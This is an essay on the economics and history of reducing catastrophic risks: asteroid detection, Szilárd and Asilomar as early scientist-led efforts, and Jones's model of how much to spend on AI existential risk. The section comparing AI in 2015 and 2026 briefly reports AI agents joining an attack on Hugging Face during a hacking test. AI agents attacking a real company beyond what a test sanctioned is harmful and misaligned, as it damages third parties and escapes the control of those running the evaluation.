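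Countries also share the cost. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that Germany paid about €130 million, or 37 per cent, of Hera's funding. Surveys are also closer to aggregate effort than deflection is, because telescopes in different places see different parts of the sky.

Whether a private person should have helped depends on the alternatives. By Newberry's figures, the past surveys cost about $31,600 for each expected life saved. That was good value for a government, but the best ordinary charities could save a life for about $3,500. A donor who counted only people alive today would have done better to give to those charities, but counting future generations might have changed the answer, which would then depend on how many people will ever live.

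Further searching is less cost-effective. Newberry suggests that another $1.2 billion could deal with the remaining large asteroids at $75,000 per life saved, but unlike the earlier figure, this estimate doesn't account for the chance of averting an impact being only 1 in 20. Including that chance raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life. A government might still accept that cost, but a private donor probably should not.

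Private donors had their best opportunity before governments took the problem seriously. In the 1990s the only search programme in the Southern Hemisphere, at an observatory in Australia, closed for lack of funds. A donor who kept it open would have paid for coverage of the southern sky that no other programme provided.

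## Szilárd and Asilomar: early action by a few scientists

Astronomers who searched for asteroids in the 1990s knew what more telescope time would achieve. People who tried to make AI safe in 2015 had much less evidence to guide them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, wanted to know whether efforts like its own ever work. Katja Grace, a research assistant there, studied two cases in which scientists acted early on a danger from their own field. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried from the 1930s to limit the danger of nuclear weapons. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments with DNA, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them.

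MIRI had a stake in the answer and picked two cases that people already cited as successes. Even so, Grace's findings were fairly unflattering to both.

To judge how closely the cases resembled work on AI, she first needed to know what made that work look unpromising. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, took six features from a conversation with Alexander Berger of GiveWell:

- **Novelty:** the danger is unlike problems that people have dealt with before.
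- **Little scientific concern:** few highly regarded scientists are worried.
- **A complex prediction:** the reasoning behind it is more complicated than, say, the basic physics of climate change.
- **A narrow solution:** the work is worth little if the danger never appears.
- **Little feedback:** people get one attempt and cannot adjust their efforts as results come in.
- **Early action:** work begins 15 years or more before the expected event.

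A donor to a project with all six features funds an untested solution to a problem that may not exist, and may never learn whether the money helped. Grace wanted to know whether any projects like this have succeeded.

### A patent on an unknown reaction

Szilárd fled Berlin for London in 1933, and there he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, strikes another nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike further nuclei. If each strike leads to k more on average, the number of strikes in the nth round is

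kⁿ

When k is below 1, the reaction dies out, as smallpox does when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. When k is 2, the reaction grows by a factor of more than 10²⁰ in 67 rounds. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, says that getting useful energy from atoms requires at least that much growth.

Szilárd applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. According to MIRI's *New report*, a summary of Grace's study of Szilárd, he may have wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thinks he wanted attention. He told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that a secret military patent guaranteed that technical and security officials would examine the idea closely. They did, but they had little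 reason to pay for research, because nobody knew of a reaction in which one neutron released several.

Much of what Szilárd put in the patent was wrong. He did not foresee fission, in which a nucleus splits into large pieces, and he planned to begin his experiments with iridium, which is 15 places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein thinks that people who took Szilárd for a crank at the time may have been right. The historian Spencer Weart says that for over five years only Szilárd concentrated on the problem. In December 1938 Szilárd wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

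That same month the chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium. When the news reached Szilárd in January, he saw at once that this might be the reaction he had been looking for, and he reinstated the patent. But his five years of thought had given him only a short lead. Ord reports that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw within about a week that a chain reaction might be possible.

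Few problems can have been more neglected than this one, but before the discovery of fission, a second scientist working on it would probably have achieved as little as Szilárd did.

### The secrecy campaign

Szilárd's head start was more useful for deciding what to do about fission. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released more than one neutron on average. Szilárd set up an experiment to find out whether it did, and asked other physicists not to publish on the question so that Germany would not learn the answer. He persuaded scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark.

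In Paris, Joliot-Curie refused. His team published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April 1939, and the April article put the number of neutrons at 3.5 per fission (the modern figure is 2.5). On 29 April, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes.

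Secrecy of this kind is a weakest-link good, since one publication gives the result to everyone. Suppose that 20 teams could each make a discovery and that each is 95 per cent likely to keep quiet. The chance that all of them do is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So even if nearly everyone agrees to keep the secret, it will probably get out. Szilárd could not punish Joliot-Curie for refusing, or offer him anything worth more than the credit for an important discovery.

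The campaign did better after that. Fermi found that graphite was good at slowing neutrons, which is necessary in a reactor, and Szilárd persuaded him not to publish. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it, and depended instead on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilárd a draft article on a substance, later called plutonium, that might make a bomb much easier to build. Turner delayed publishing the article at Szilárd's request.

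It is hard to tell how much either secret mattered. Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. The Germans had also worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb themselves by July 1940. Secrecy could even give information away. Soviet scientists noticed that leading physicists' names were disappearing from the journals and realised that the United States must be working on a bomb.

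Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average over the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may have made little difference, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, mostly because it led physicists to review one another's papers for security. The government later took over this system for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

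### The letter to Roosevelt

Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, in which Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb, and the letter Einstein signed on 2 August 1939 eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Grace agrees that the two men alerted Roosevelt but doubts that they caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

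In response, Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which first met on 21 October. Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021) describes an army officer on the committee telling Szilárd that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good. The committee approved $6,000 for research but took months to hand it over.

The decisive push came from Britain. In 1941 British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, but Lyman Briggs, the committee's chairman, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian who worked on the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He convinced American scientists, and Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then went to Roosevelt and got the money. According to Ord, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb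 in the three years to September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the next three.

Wellerstein doubts the bomb would have come any later if Szilárd had never arranged the letter. He expects some other part of the government, such as the navy, would have formed a similar committee. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from 1945, offers some support for this. In March 1939, before Szilárd had approached Einstein, a physicist at Columbia University arranged for Fermi to meet navy officials, who asked to be kept informed. Ord gives Szilárd more credit, both for starting the government's commitment and for securing resources for early experiments.

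By either account, the letter had much less effect than its fame suggests. The people who changed the outcome had a specific technical report and access to someone who could act on it.

### Fear of a German bomb

A more serious criticism of the letter is that it may have made the world more dangerous, because Szilárd tried to protect people from nuclear weapons by getting a government to build them.

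*Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015), a post on Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, explains that after Hiroshima the Manhattan Project's publicists exaggerated the race with Germany because it made a good story and seemed to justify the project. The scientists who had lobbied for the bomb, however, sincerely feared that Germany might be ahead. Ord counts this fear as a key motive for both the American and British programmes. But at the end of the war, according to HistoryNet, the Allies discovered "to their amazement" that Germany had never come close to building a bomb.

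The German government also seems to have feared an American bomb. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* reports that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg later attributed his government's interest in nuclear physics to that concern. If he was right, both sides hurried partly because they feared the other would build a bomb.

The American programme then helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. Soviet spies obtained detailed designs, and the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 proved that a bomb would work, which had been one of the most valuable secrets. A government may hesitate to spend a fortune on a project that might fail. With that doubt removed, the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

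Szilárd's fear was still reasonable in 1939. Fission had been discovered in Germany, the German war office had a project, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. The Allies' failure to check on the German programme is harder to excuse. Ord finds it surprising that they spied on it so little when fear of it was driving their own.

The disarmament movement also raised the question of whether a contribution helps or harms. A person who joins a race to keep a dangerous technology out of worse hands may bring the danger closer for everyone, in which case a larger contribution does not necessarily do more good. Szilárd's secrecy campaign carried less of this risk, because withholding results slowed work on the bomb for anyone who depended on them. If Wellerstein is right that the letter hardly affected when the bomb was built, Szilárd deserves little credit or blame for it.

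### Experts without authority

Once the bomb existed, Szilárd tried to influence what the government did with it. In 1945 he visited James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, to argue against dropping it on Japan. Byrnes disliked his "desire to participate in policymaking". In July, Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition that probably never reached President Truman.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a report on these failures by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis. Burja and Lerangis conclude that prestige, expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people are not enough, and that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Their other main example is Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected physicist of the time after Einstein. Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt told him in 1944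 that he agreed, but the next month Roosevelt and Churchill secretly decided to keep the project hidden and to put Bohr under surveillance.

Palladium contrasts Szilárd with Bush, who spent years learning how Washington worked before asking Roosevelt to create a new research organisation. Roosevelt approved it in less than ten minutes. Bush had allies in the right positions and a plan they could carry out, whereas Szilárd could collect signatures but had no leverage.

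Langosco accepts a weaker version of the thesis, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they hope to change. One commenter on the review thinks Szilárd and Bohr simply had a very hard task. Szilárd had arranged to get a memorandum to Roosevelt, who died before it reached him.

Bush's record supports the commenter. He too feared an arms race, and he pressed the secretary of war to place the bomb under international control after the war. As an insider, he had nearly every advantage Szilárd lacked, but he failed too, because relations with the Soviet Union broke down. Szilárd had some influence after the war. He campaigned to take nuclear energy out of the army's hands, and Congress put it under civilian control. He also helped found organisations that shaped the later disarmament movement.

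### Preparing for one particular future

Some people who declined to give to the Singularity Institute objected that it was preparing for one specific scenario. In one version of the objection, the Institute's work would matter only if several things all turned out to be true:

1. An AI becomes able to improve itself very rapidly.
2. Some design for such an AI would be safe.
3. Mathematicians can prove that the design is safe.
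4. The Institute's own team finds the proof.
5. The team gets somebody to build that design before a rival builds another.

If each step has a 1 in 2 chance once the earlier ones have come true, all five have a chance of

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or 3 per cent

If each step has an 80 per cent chance, the overall chance is 33 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on guesses about each step, and even a 3 per cent chance might justify contributing if the alternative were extinction.

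The objection also concerned evidence. If 10 per cent of patients would normally have a heart attack within ten years, and only 5 per cent of those on a new treatment do, the treatment is probably working. Suppose instead that researchers claim their $5 million programme has cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save an expected 16 million lives at about 30 cents each, far less than the cost per life saved by any vaccine. But nobody could check the claim, because the most likely result is no catastrophe with or without the programme.

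Szilárd's story makes the objection more concrete. Humanitarians in 1910 who wanted to protect the world from future discoveries in physics would have known about radioactivity, but they could not have foreseen fission, chain reactions or the enrichment of uranium. They would probably have done more good by trying to prevent the First World War. Even Szilárd, who was thinking about the right kind of reaction in 1934, could do little until 1939. When Grace asked Wellerstein for other cases of useful preparation many years ahead, he could offer only predictions of nuclear rockets and hydrogen bombs, and people had mostly responded to those by investing in the weapons.

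Donors who accept this argument might prefer work that would help in many possible futures, such as storing seeds in case of an agricultural disaster. But the argument was strongest when nobody knew what kind of machine to expect. Researchers in 2026 may still be preparing for the wrong failure, but they can test at least some of their ideas on actual AI systems. That puts them closer to Szilárd's position after the discovery of fission than before it.

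### How the biologists stopped

In the early 1970s Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford University joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put this combination, called recombinant DNA, into living bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course, and Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

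In 1973 Herbert Boyer described a much easier method of combining DNA at a scientific meeting. It worked with DNA from any two organisms, and people with little training in handling microbes could use it. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. The Academy set up a committee under Berg, which called in July 1974 for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments. Many biologists disliked the moratorium, but all of them complied.

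The moratorium gave scientists time to organise the conference at Asilomar. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin told the participants that they and their institutions could be liable if anyone was harmed. The talk frightened many of them into wanting an agreement by the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations.

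Most research could resume under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, and scientists would put off the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most biological research in the United States, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily.

The Asilomar conference took place less than two years after Boyer's talk. The process cost very little. Pollack's main contribution was to complain to a colleague, and the public contributed nothing because no one asked them to. A moratorium is a case of mutual restraint.

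### Whether Asilomar resembled AI in 2015

Grace found that Asilomar had some but not all of Berger's six features. The danger was fairly novel, since nobody knew what organisms the new method would create. But scientists already handled dangerous microbes and had seen the damage a species can do when introduced to a new continent. The prediction was as complex as those about AI, and it depended on speculation in several fields outside the participants' training.

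Apart from better laboratory safety, the solutions were mostly narrow, because the moratorium delayed promising research and would have been a waste if there had been no risk. There was also little room for feedback, since a dangerous organism might be impossible to recall once it escaped.

Asilomar differed most clearly from work on AI risk in 2015 in who raised the alarm and how near the risks were. Leading molecular biologists, three of whom had won or would win Nobel Prizes, were among those who raised it, whereas AI researchers rarely led the work on AI risk. The biologists were also worrying about experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on anything more than five years away.

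This timing makes the case less encouraging for MIRI. Grace found no sign that anybody had prepared for recombinant DNA years in advance, yet scientists organised a large response once the danger seemed close. The danger turned out to be almost non-existent, so Asilomar never tested whether a late response is good enough, and it doesn't show that early work is unnecessary.

### Whether the danger was real and the effort helped

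Recombinant DNA research has been fairly safe, but scientists still dispute whether their predecessors should have known that it would be. Berg said later that members of his committee thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* also reports that in 2007 he thought they had overestimated the danger but had been sensible to be careful when they had no data.

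He has a good point, since precautions against a small chance of disaster will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

Grace therefore asked what the precautions would have done if the danger had been real. Suppose that organisms escape from a laboratory once a month on average and that new rules halve the rate. If the organism causes a mild stomach ache, the rules prevent half the illness. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they only lengthen the average wait from one month to two. When escapes happen at random, the chance of getting through a year without one is

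e^(−12) ≈ 0.000006 without the rules, and e^(−6) ≈ 0.0025 with them

So the rules would have had to be almost perfect to protect against an extreme danger, and they were not. They relied partly on weakened bacteria that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory, but these turned out to be hardier than scientists had believed.

Grace is unsure whether the biologists would have stopped altogether if the risk had looked worse. Scientists tended to think other people's experiments were dangerous and their own were safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Many participants wanted to continue their research and keep the government from regulating it, and some believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

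The conference had other benefits. It forced newcomers to the field to learn basic laboratory safety and helped biologists win public trust. It probably also helped them avoid legislation, which was good for them but not necessarily for everyone else. But Baltimore thinks worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural diseases, which would make better weapons.

The case is good evidence that a small group of scientists can get their colleagues to pause profitable or exciting work, but weak evidence that such a group can prevent a catastrophe, because there may not have been one to prevent.

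### The same features in 2026

Several of Grace's comparisons no longer hold. The table shows her scores for Asilomar and for AI in 2015 alongside new scores for Szilárd and for AI in 2026.

| Feature | Szilárd, 1934 | Asilomar, 1975 | AI, 2015 | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Little scientific concern | Yes | No | Largely | No |
| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
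| Narrow solution | Mostly | Mostly | Mixed | Mixed |
| Little feedback | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Action 15 years or more ahead | No, 11 years | No | Mostly | Not for those who expect it soon |

Concern among scientists has changed most, and in this respect AI now looks more like Asilomar than like Szilárd's lonely campaign. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on the most advanced systems. The calls to slow down in 2026 include the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July and an essay in September by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him, published a paper with other researchers the same month. Other experts still think the danger is exaggerated,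 but prominent biologists also disagreed with one another in 1975.

The expected date has also moved closer. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that AI helping to improve itself "is starting to happen across the industry". Anyone who accepts this is preparing for a danger a few years away at most, as the biologists were, while those who expect the Singularity in 2045 are still acting more than 15 years ahead.

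AI researchers also have more feedback to learn from. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. The biologists at Asilomar had no comparable accident to study. Incidents like this can reveal weak safeguards, but they may be a poor guide to much more capable machines, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues.

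The danger is as novel as it was in 2015, and the predictions are still hard to check. Grace wrote then that people feared outcomes such as government by machines, for which there were no obvious policies, and that is still true.

### Why a pause was easier in 1974

Scientists have become more worried about AI, but this has not led to a moratorium like the one in 1974. AI Impacts found no sign of a pause by the end of 2023, when Google had just announced its most capable model yet.

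This is not because the estimated risk is lower. Berg's committee stopped research over a danger its members thought probably negligible. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. By one account, the physicist Arthur Compton would continue only if the chance was no more than about 3 in a million, though his colleague Hans Bethe insisted it was impossible. With 2.3 billion people alive then, Compton's limit amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The median AI researcher in the survey Leigh cited gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If we treat that as a 5 per cent chance that all 8 billion people die, that is 400 million expected deaths.

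The biologists found it easier to stop because their field was small, one public agency paid for most of the work, and few companies were involved. These reasons have little to do with the size of the danger. According to Grace, the astronomer Martin Rees suspects that a voluntary agreement would be harder to reach today, partly because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers and investors to a rival that doesn't.

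Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one proposal a company can carry out by itself.

Work on AI safety looks more likely to succeed than it did in 2015, because more scientists are willing to help and researchers can learn from real systems. But the field is also less neglected, which reduces what one more person adds. As an invented example, suppose the chance of success has doubled since then and the number of people doing the work, n, has grown 50 times. If one more person adds an amount proportional to 1/n, a newcomer now adds 2/50, or 1/25, as much as before. This estimate applies to an ordinary extra researcher, not to an employee who, like Pollack, hears about a dangerous experiment and can get it stopped.

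## Covid-19: a benchmark for what a society should spend

In 2020 people gave up a large amount of income to lower their chance of dying, so the Covid-19 pandemic is a rare record of what a whole country will pay for safety. Charles Jones, whose spending estimates Leigh cited, used it as a benchmark for AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He puts the American loss at nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year), when the mortality rate was about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so he suggests that spending a similar share on reducing that risk could be worthwhile.

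Jones says the comparison has many limitations and does not want to "dwell on" it. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. Early in the pandemic, he and two colleagues estimated that if it was going to kill 0.44 per cent of people, society would be willing to pay 28 per cent of a year's GDP to avoid it altogether.

Comparing 4 per cent with 0.3 per cent is also a problem because the 1.3 million Americans who died of Covid did so despite everyone's precautions. The mortality rate therefore measures the harm that the spending failed to prevent. To judge what the spending achieved, we would need to know how many more people would have died without it.

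Jones therefore relies mainly on the value of a statistical life, which American government agencies put at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than GDP per person of about $85,000. People can be willing to pay more than a year's income because they are protecting perhaps 40 more years of life. Spread over ten or twenty years, $100,000 is $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or very roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

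### The formula

Jones imagines one typical person who stands for the whole country. This person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk of extinction, and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The aim is to make the following as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming c now, and δ(x) is the risk of extinction, which falls as spending x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β reduces it slightly because it comes later.

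One more dollar of spending costs u′(c), the benefit of the last dollar of consumption. In return, the risk falls by −δ′(x), which saves that fraction of βV. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing them by u′(c) × c, and then multiplying and dividing the right-hand side by δ(x) gives

x/c = [−δ′(x) × x/δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV/(u′(c) × c)]

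The first bracket is the responsiveness of the risk, the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The last bracket is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. So spending relative to consumption, x/c, should equal the responsiveness times the risk times the value of remaining life. If s is the share of income spent on safety, x/c equals s/(1 − s).

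Jones works an example with numbers he regards as low. He takes the responsiveness to be 0.01 and the risk to be 1 per cent. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

This level is best because spending slightly more would cost about as much as the added safety is worth. For a single year, 1.8 per cent of $56,000 is about $1,000, and raising that by 1 per cent costs another $10. The risk then falls by a ten-thousandth, from 1 per cent to 0.9999 per cent. That reduction of one in a million is also worth $10 if a life is worth $10 million.

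The responsiveness is the least well supported of the three numbers, because Jones can only call the value of 0.01 plausible. In his January 2025 draft, he wrote that spending at least 1.8 per cent was "likely optimal", but by March he had softened this to "could be optimal".

### The best budget in the full model

Responsiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so for his main results Jones specifies how the risk falls:

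δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent. The baseline also assumes that the danger arrives in ten years, and it gives no weight to future generations.

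On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year. This figure is the same in the January and March drafts. The March draft adds the risk that would remain, and both give results for changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
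| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
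| Some value on future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is smaller than in the baseline if spending is less effective, because safety work is then less worth buying, and also if spending is more effective, because a smaller sum is then enough. In the last row, Jones counts a future population only as large as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a typical American now.

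Sometimes even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. By Jones's approximation, this happens when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The typical person is 40 and will have 30 years left when the danger comes, so after discounting, Jones values the rest of that life at about 120 years of consumption. WTP is then 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6, and the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the left-hand side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were only 0.1%.

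Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2 per cent.

| Simulations | Average best budget | Best budget is zero | Best budget is at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value on future people | 8.1% | 33.1% of runs | 65.1% of runs |
| Some value on future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
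| Initial risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The 65 per cent figure depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that the country should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP. A government also has to choose one budget without knowing which run matches reality, and the best budget under that uncertainty may differ from the average of the best budgets across runs.

### Ten years of costs

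Jones's baseline result seems to contain a mistake about time. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 each year for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even removing the whole 1 per cent risk would be worth only $100,000.

The mistake seems to be that he counts ten years of spending when he works out how far the risk falls, but sets only one year of lost consumption against it. His introduction allows for this by spreading the $100,000 over ten or twenty years, and his simple example needs the same adjustment. The 1.8 per cent is right for a single year's payment, but if it takes ten years of payments to lower the risk that far, the figure is 0.18 per cent a year.

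With the cost of all ten years included and the rest of the baseline unchanged, the first dollar is worth spending only if

0.69 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 120 > 1

where 0.69 is the rate at which the first spending removes the removable risk, as a share of it per year of GDP. The initial risk δ₀ therefore has to be above about 2.4 per cent. At Jones's 1 per cent, the best budget is zero, and it would be zero in most of his simulations with risks up to 2 per cent as well. At 5 per cent, one of the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Leigh cited, the best budget is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

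A country may still be justified in spending something if the risk is 1 per cent, because the effectiveness of the spending is a guess. In slides from August 2025, Jones concluded more modestly that spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or $100 billion, is easy to justify. That is about $290 a year for each American, or $2,900 over ten years. To be worth that much at $10 million a life, the programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, from 1 per cent to 0.97. This is about two and a half times the reduction assumed in the baseline for the same money, but it may still be realistic, since people would presumably fund the most promising work first. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, put current spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of GDP.

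Jones has since repeated the higher figures. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he suggested spending at least 1 per cent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and again gave the average of about 8 per cent. He said he did not know exactly what the right number was, only that it was far more than anyone was spending, which is easier to defend than any particular percentage.

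### How far to trust the researchers' estimates

Whether the risk is 1 per cent or 5 per cent now matters a great deal. In the survey Leigh cited, the average answers were above 10 per cent, higher than either median. Jones wrote of risks over the next decade in drafts of the paper, but over the next "decade or two" in the published version, a chapter in a book on the economics of AI.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use an earlier survey, from 2022, in which the median answer was also 5 per cent. They admit to some doubts about such surveys. In one from 2018, small changes in the wording of a question had an implausibly large effect on the answers. People have also been poor at predicting progress in AI. In August 2021, forecasters gave ranges that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the following year's scores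 on four tests of AI systems. By June 2022, the best scores on two of the tests were outside those ranges.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2023; the title slide has the wrong year), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, responds to Jones's paper and lists other possible biases, including overconfidence and the tendency to think an event likely because examples come easily to mind. People also tend to overstate small probabilities. Someone whose considered opinion is 1 in 1,000 may write down 1 per cent, which in Jones's model raises the budget from zero to 15.8 per cent.

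Lashkari also quotes two critics of the AI Impacts survey. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the people behind it part of a "well-funded panic campaign". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objects that many of the questions are written from the point of view of people who already expect disaster. Dietterich's criticism is more useful because leading questions can distort answers even when everyone is honest, whereas a survey's funding does not show that its answers are wrong.

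Jones's use of the figures raises two further difficulties. First, the survey counted a permanent loss of human power as well as extinction, but people who lose power may go on living, and the value of a statistical life measures only what avoiding death is worth. Second, Ord's estimate of 10 per cent covers a century. Spread evenly, it would be about 1 per cent a decade, but if AI is what McAleese calls a step risk, the figure for the coming decade depends mostly on whether superintelligent machines arrive in that time.

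So the surveys are good evidence that many well-informed people do not consider the risk negligible, but they are much too rough to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent risk.

### A case that does not depend on future generations

Like Jones in his main calculation, Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations. Their reason is political. Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government cannot base its policy on this argument, because many voters do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future people never existed. The argument also goes too far, since it would justify extreme sacrifices today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

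They start instead from the danger to Americans now alive, and they include nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for an AI catastrophe, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 per cent

A constant risk per decade would then be about 1.85 per cent. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least

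5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03 per cent

After a small adjustment for people who would die of something else first, the risk is about 1 per cent a decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

These are expert judgements too, and AI accounts for more than half of the total. Shulman and Thornley call their AI estimates the most speculative of the three, because nuclear weapons and engineered germs already existed when they wrote, but machines with general human-level intelligence did not. Their estimate for nuclear war, about 3 per cent, is lower than Ord's. They argue that the estimates need not be very accurate, because a measure is often worthwhile as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

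Whether a small reduction in risk is worth buying depends on its cost. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent is worth $1,000 to each American, or about $340 billion to the whole country. A government could buy a good deal of protective equipment for much less. Shulman and Thornley suggest better masks and suits, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic, and stricter safety in laboratories. They compare the cost of each measure with what it achieves so, unlike Jones, they don't have to guess the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. But specific, well-understood purchases are much easier to find for pandemics than for AI.

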